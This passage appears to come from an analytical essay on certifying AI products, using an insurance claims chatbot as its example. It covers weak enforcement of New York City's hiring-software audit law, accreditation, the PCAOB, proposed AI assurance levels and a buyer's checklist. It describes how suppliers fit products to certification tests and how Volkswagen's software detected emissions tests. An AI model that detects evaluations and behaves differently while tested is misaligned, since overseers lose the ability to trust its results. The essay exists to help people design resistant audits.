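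If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers also have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions. Under the city's narrow interpretation, software generally counts only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules conclusions from other factors. An employer that describes a score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

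In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University published a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the team called "null compliance".

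New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's hotline with questions about such software, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

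A better law would apply to every employer that uses scores from such software, whatever weight it gives them, and would make employers declare publicly whether they use any. Anyone could then notice when an employer broke the law by not making a declaration. The regulator would also have to look for violations itself, since a rejected candidate rarely knows that software scored her. For claims chatbots, a duty to certify should apply to any system that tells customers whether a loss is covered. If it applied only to systems that "replace" a claims handler, suppliers would say that their chatbots only provide information.

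### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. In Gujarat, auditors working under the usual arrangement reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that such readings attract less attention from the regulator than very low ones would.

The auditors falsified those readings, but a company can also get a good result by changing its behaviour during the test. The auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had automated this practice, using software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The EU later added tests on ordinary roads, where it is harder for software to detect a test.

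A chatbot supplier may be able to earn a misleading certificate without cheating. If the certification scheme tests only the first reply, the supplier can improve first replies and neglect the rest of the conversation. If the scheme requires one particular measure of fairness, the supplier will work on that one. Gornet and Maxwell fear that a standard with only a few measures would make selective reporting of fairness more common.

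*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and that they protect their criteria against gaming. The second recommendation conflicts with the demand for published requirements. A certification scheme for chatbots can satisfy both by publishing the definition of a wrong answer, the limit on wrong answers and the types of claims it tests, while keeping the test claims secret until it replaces them.

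The scheme owner should also compare test results with what happens to real customers. If certified chatbots keep improving on the test but the number of justified complaints stays the same, suppliers are probably fitting their products to the test. The owner can also plot the results of all registered tests. Suppose the limit is 17 errors, and 30 chatbots have 15 to 17 errors while only two have 18 to 20. Honest testing is unlikely to produce such a sharp break at the limit, unless most suppliers tested privately first and applied only when they expected to pass.

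### Do accreditation and trained auditors help?

Accreditation helps against incompetent assessors, but less against competent ones who have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors had the required qualifications and renewed their certification regularly, yet many of their reports were false. TÜV Rheinland was a designated notified body when it assessed PIP. Accreditation could do more if the accreditation body repeated some of the assessor's tests instead of mainly examining the assessor's staff and procedures.

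The same problem limits the British plan. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, counted more than 524 companies offering services to check AI systems. Specialised independent firms made up a relatively small part of this market. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the ministry considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with professionals and left the other two for later.

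According to techUK, a trade association for technology companies, the ministry planned to bring together a group of professional bodies and other organisations. In its first year, the group would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and set out what information they should have access to. It would then work on professional certificates, probably starting with auditors. GOV.UK has since marked the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 government, so current policy may differ.

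Starting with professionals makes sense where few people have the right skills, and a right to information would address part of the problem in the PIP case. But a voluntary code won't protect an auditor whose employer loses a client each time she reports a failure. A professional body could help her if it expelled members who signed false reports, because she could then tell her employer that she would lose her profession if she signed one.

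### Public reports and the power to withdraw

Publishing certification records lets outsiders find problems that the scheme owner has missed or ignored. Edelman could do his study because TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published their lists of members. The students in New York could count audit reports because employers had to post them. A scheme therefore needs at least a public directory of certificates, and published test results are better.

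Some information must stay confidential, such as security weaknesses that a supplier hasn't yet repaired. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. For the claims chatbot, the published part could include the test results and the reasons for any failed attempt without revealing how to attack the system.

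A certifier needs the power to withdraw certificates, but this power is of little use if nobody looks for violations. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Each revocation would have meant losing a paying member. Scheme owners should publish how many certificates they have suspended or withdrawn and why. A long period without withdrawals is more likely to mean that the checks are weak than that every product is excellent.

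Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Liability would give certifiers a financial reason to be careful, though they would pass on the cost in higher fees and might refuse to certify unusual products. Gornet and Maxwell similarly argue that certification works only if people who suffer harm have a way to seek redress.

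### Lessons from financial audits

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for the most advanced AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private non-profit that oversees the auditors of companies on American stock exchanges under a 2002 law. It decides who may audit those companies, investigates audit firms and imposes fines.

The PCAOB uses these powers. It has announced sanctions against five firms at once, fining them a total of $165,000, mostly for not telling their clients' audit committees what they were required to. Securities Lawyer 101's *Accell Audit & Compliance, P.A. Permanently Revoked by the PCAOB* describes a firm that audited 28 companies a year, did not pay a $40,000 fine, and eventually lost its registration permanently.

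Oversight can be slow to catch bad audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had existed for over 20 years when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shut down the audit firm BF Borgers in 2024. According to the SEC, the firm had held no planning meetings for its audits and had falsified its working papers to make them look compliant (Fortune, 2024). More than 1,500 SEC filings contained its work.

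The American model also leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because companies still pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC recommended requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law did not include this requirement. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of independent auditors. To address this conflict, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, and that researchers urgently explore other ways to pay for audits.

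Insurers could also apply pressure, because they lose money when they trust a misleading certificate. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers use audit reports when deciding whom to cover, and that the industry create accreditation programmes for auditors. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and would benefit from this market.

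A company that sells liability cover to the home insurer would have good reason to ask how a laboratory tested the claims chatbot. But it would mainly care about errors that lead to lawsuits, so it would have little reason to press for fewer wrongful rejections of small claims.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly report on a particular system. At higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine more of the company.

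| Level | Position in the proposal |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and a starting point for the most capable AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors could rule out significant deception by the company |

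The levels make it easier to see which claims an audit can't support. An audit at either of the two levels feasible today, for example, can't rule out that the company deceived its auditors, as PIP did. A buyer could still mistake a high level for a sign that the product is safe, even though an AAL-2 audit might conclude, with good evidence, that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers of security software can misread the Common Criteria's assurance levels in the same way.

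The proposal covers companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, not insurance chatbots. The claims chatbot may depend on such a model, though, so its supplier could learn from an audit of the developer how well the developer protects customer data, but not how often the chatbot misreads a policy. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that already assess AI and would gain from more demand for audits.

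The paper's most useful idea for certificates of any kind is that conclusions should expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor would list those assumptions, such as the model version, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if one changed. Under most schemes, a certificate stays valid until its expiry date unless somebody intervenes. Automatic expiry would require the supplier to show that the certificate still applies.

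### Can a modest certificate be honest?

A certificate can leave out important qualities without misleading anyone. Suppose a laboratory tests version 3.2 of the claims chatbot, and the certifier confirms only that the chatbot gave 12 wrong answers in 2,546 home insurance claims in German. The certificate gives the date, the definition of a wrong answer and the name of the laboratory. It also states that nobody assessed fairness, security or answers in other languages. An insurer can learn from this certificate even though no international standard defines the test. The Spanish software certificates, which cover one characteristic of one version, show that a scheme can work this way.

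Gornet and Maxwell object that a fixed certificate can't keep up with a changing system. They add that a mark could never fully suit a particular context, because it would then no longer apply everywhere. This second objection is serious for a mark meant to certify "ethical AI", but it matters little for the claims chatbot. The insurer wants to know how the chatbot handles the insurer's own policies, and a certificate limited to those is more useful than one meant to cover all insurance.

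Few people read the small print. TRUSTe's terms claimed little and even forbade reliance on its seal, yet one of its clients credited the seal with more registrations. An accurate certificate can therefore mislead if the supplier turns it into a logo. A certificate that covers little should state its scope in its name, such as "Tested for correct answers on home insurance in German", and the scheme should forbid suppliers from shortening the name to "certified AI". The scheme should also test the name, for example by showing it to 200 customers and asking whether the certificate covers data protection. If many say yes, the scheme needs to change the name before it issues the first certificate.

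A narrow certificate is most useful when it covers the product's main risk. Keeping its claims modest doesn't justify leaving out the quality that matters most. A certificate for a chatbot's response times could be accurate in every detail, but it would distract customers from the chatbot's wrong rulings.

### Questions to ask about any certificate

The insurer can put the following questions to both suppliers. It should ask to see documents, because a salesperson may not know the answers.

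- **What exactly does the certificate cover?** It should name the product, the version, the language and the use. If it names only the company, nobody may have tested the chatbot.
- **Which requirement could the product have failed?** A good answer contains a limit, such as fewer than 1 per cent wrong answers. "Our commitment to responsible AI" is not a requirement.
- **What were the results?** The insurer needs the error rates, the number of test answers and separate figures for different groups of customers.
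- **How many attempts did the supplier need?** A product that barely meets the limit, or even misses it, can pass by chance if the supplier tries often enough.
- **Who chose the assessor, who paid, and how much?** If the fee wouldn't cover the hours that the test requires, the assessor probably didn't do all of the work.
- **Did the assessor test the live product without warning?** If every test took place on the supplier's premises by appointment, customers may be using something different.
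- **Has anyone repeated the assessor's work?** A second laboratory's result is better evidence than a statement that the first one is reliable.
- **What has changed since the test?** The supplier should list every update to the model, the instructions and the policy database.
- **How many products has the scheme refused, and how many certificates has it withdrawn?** If the answer to both is none, the insurer should find out why.
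- **What did the assessor leave out?** The insurer will have to test those qualities itself or accept the risk.
- **Who pays if the certificate is wrong?** The contract should settle this before the first customer relies on a wrong answer.
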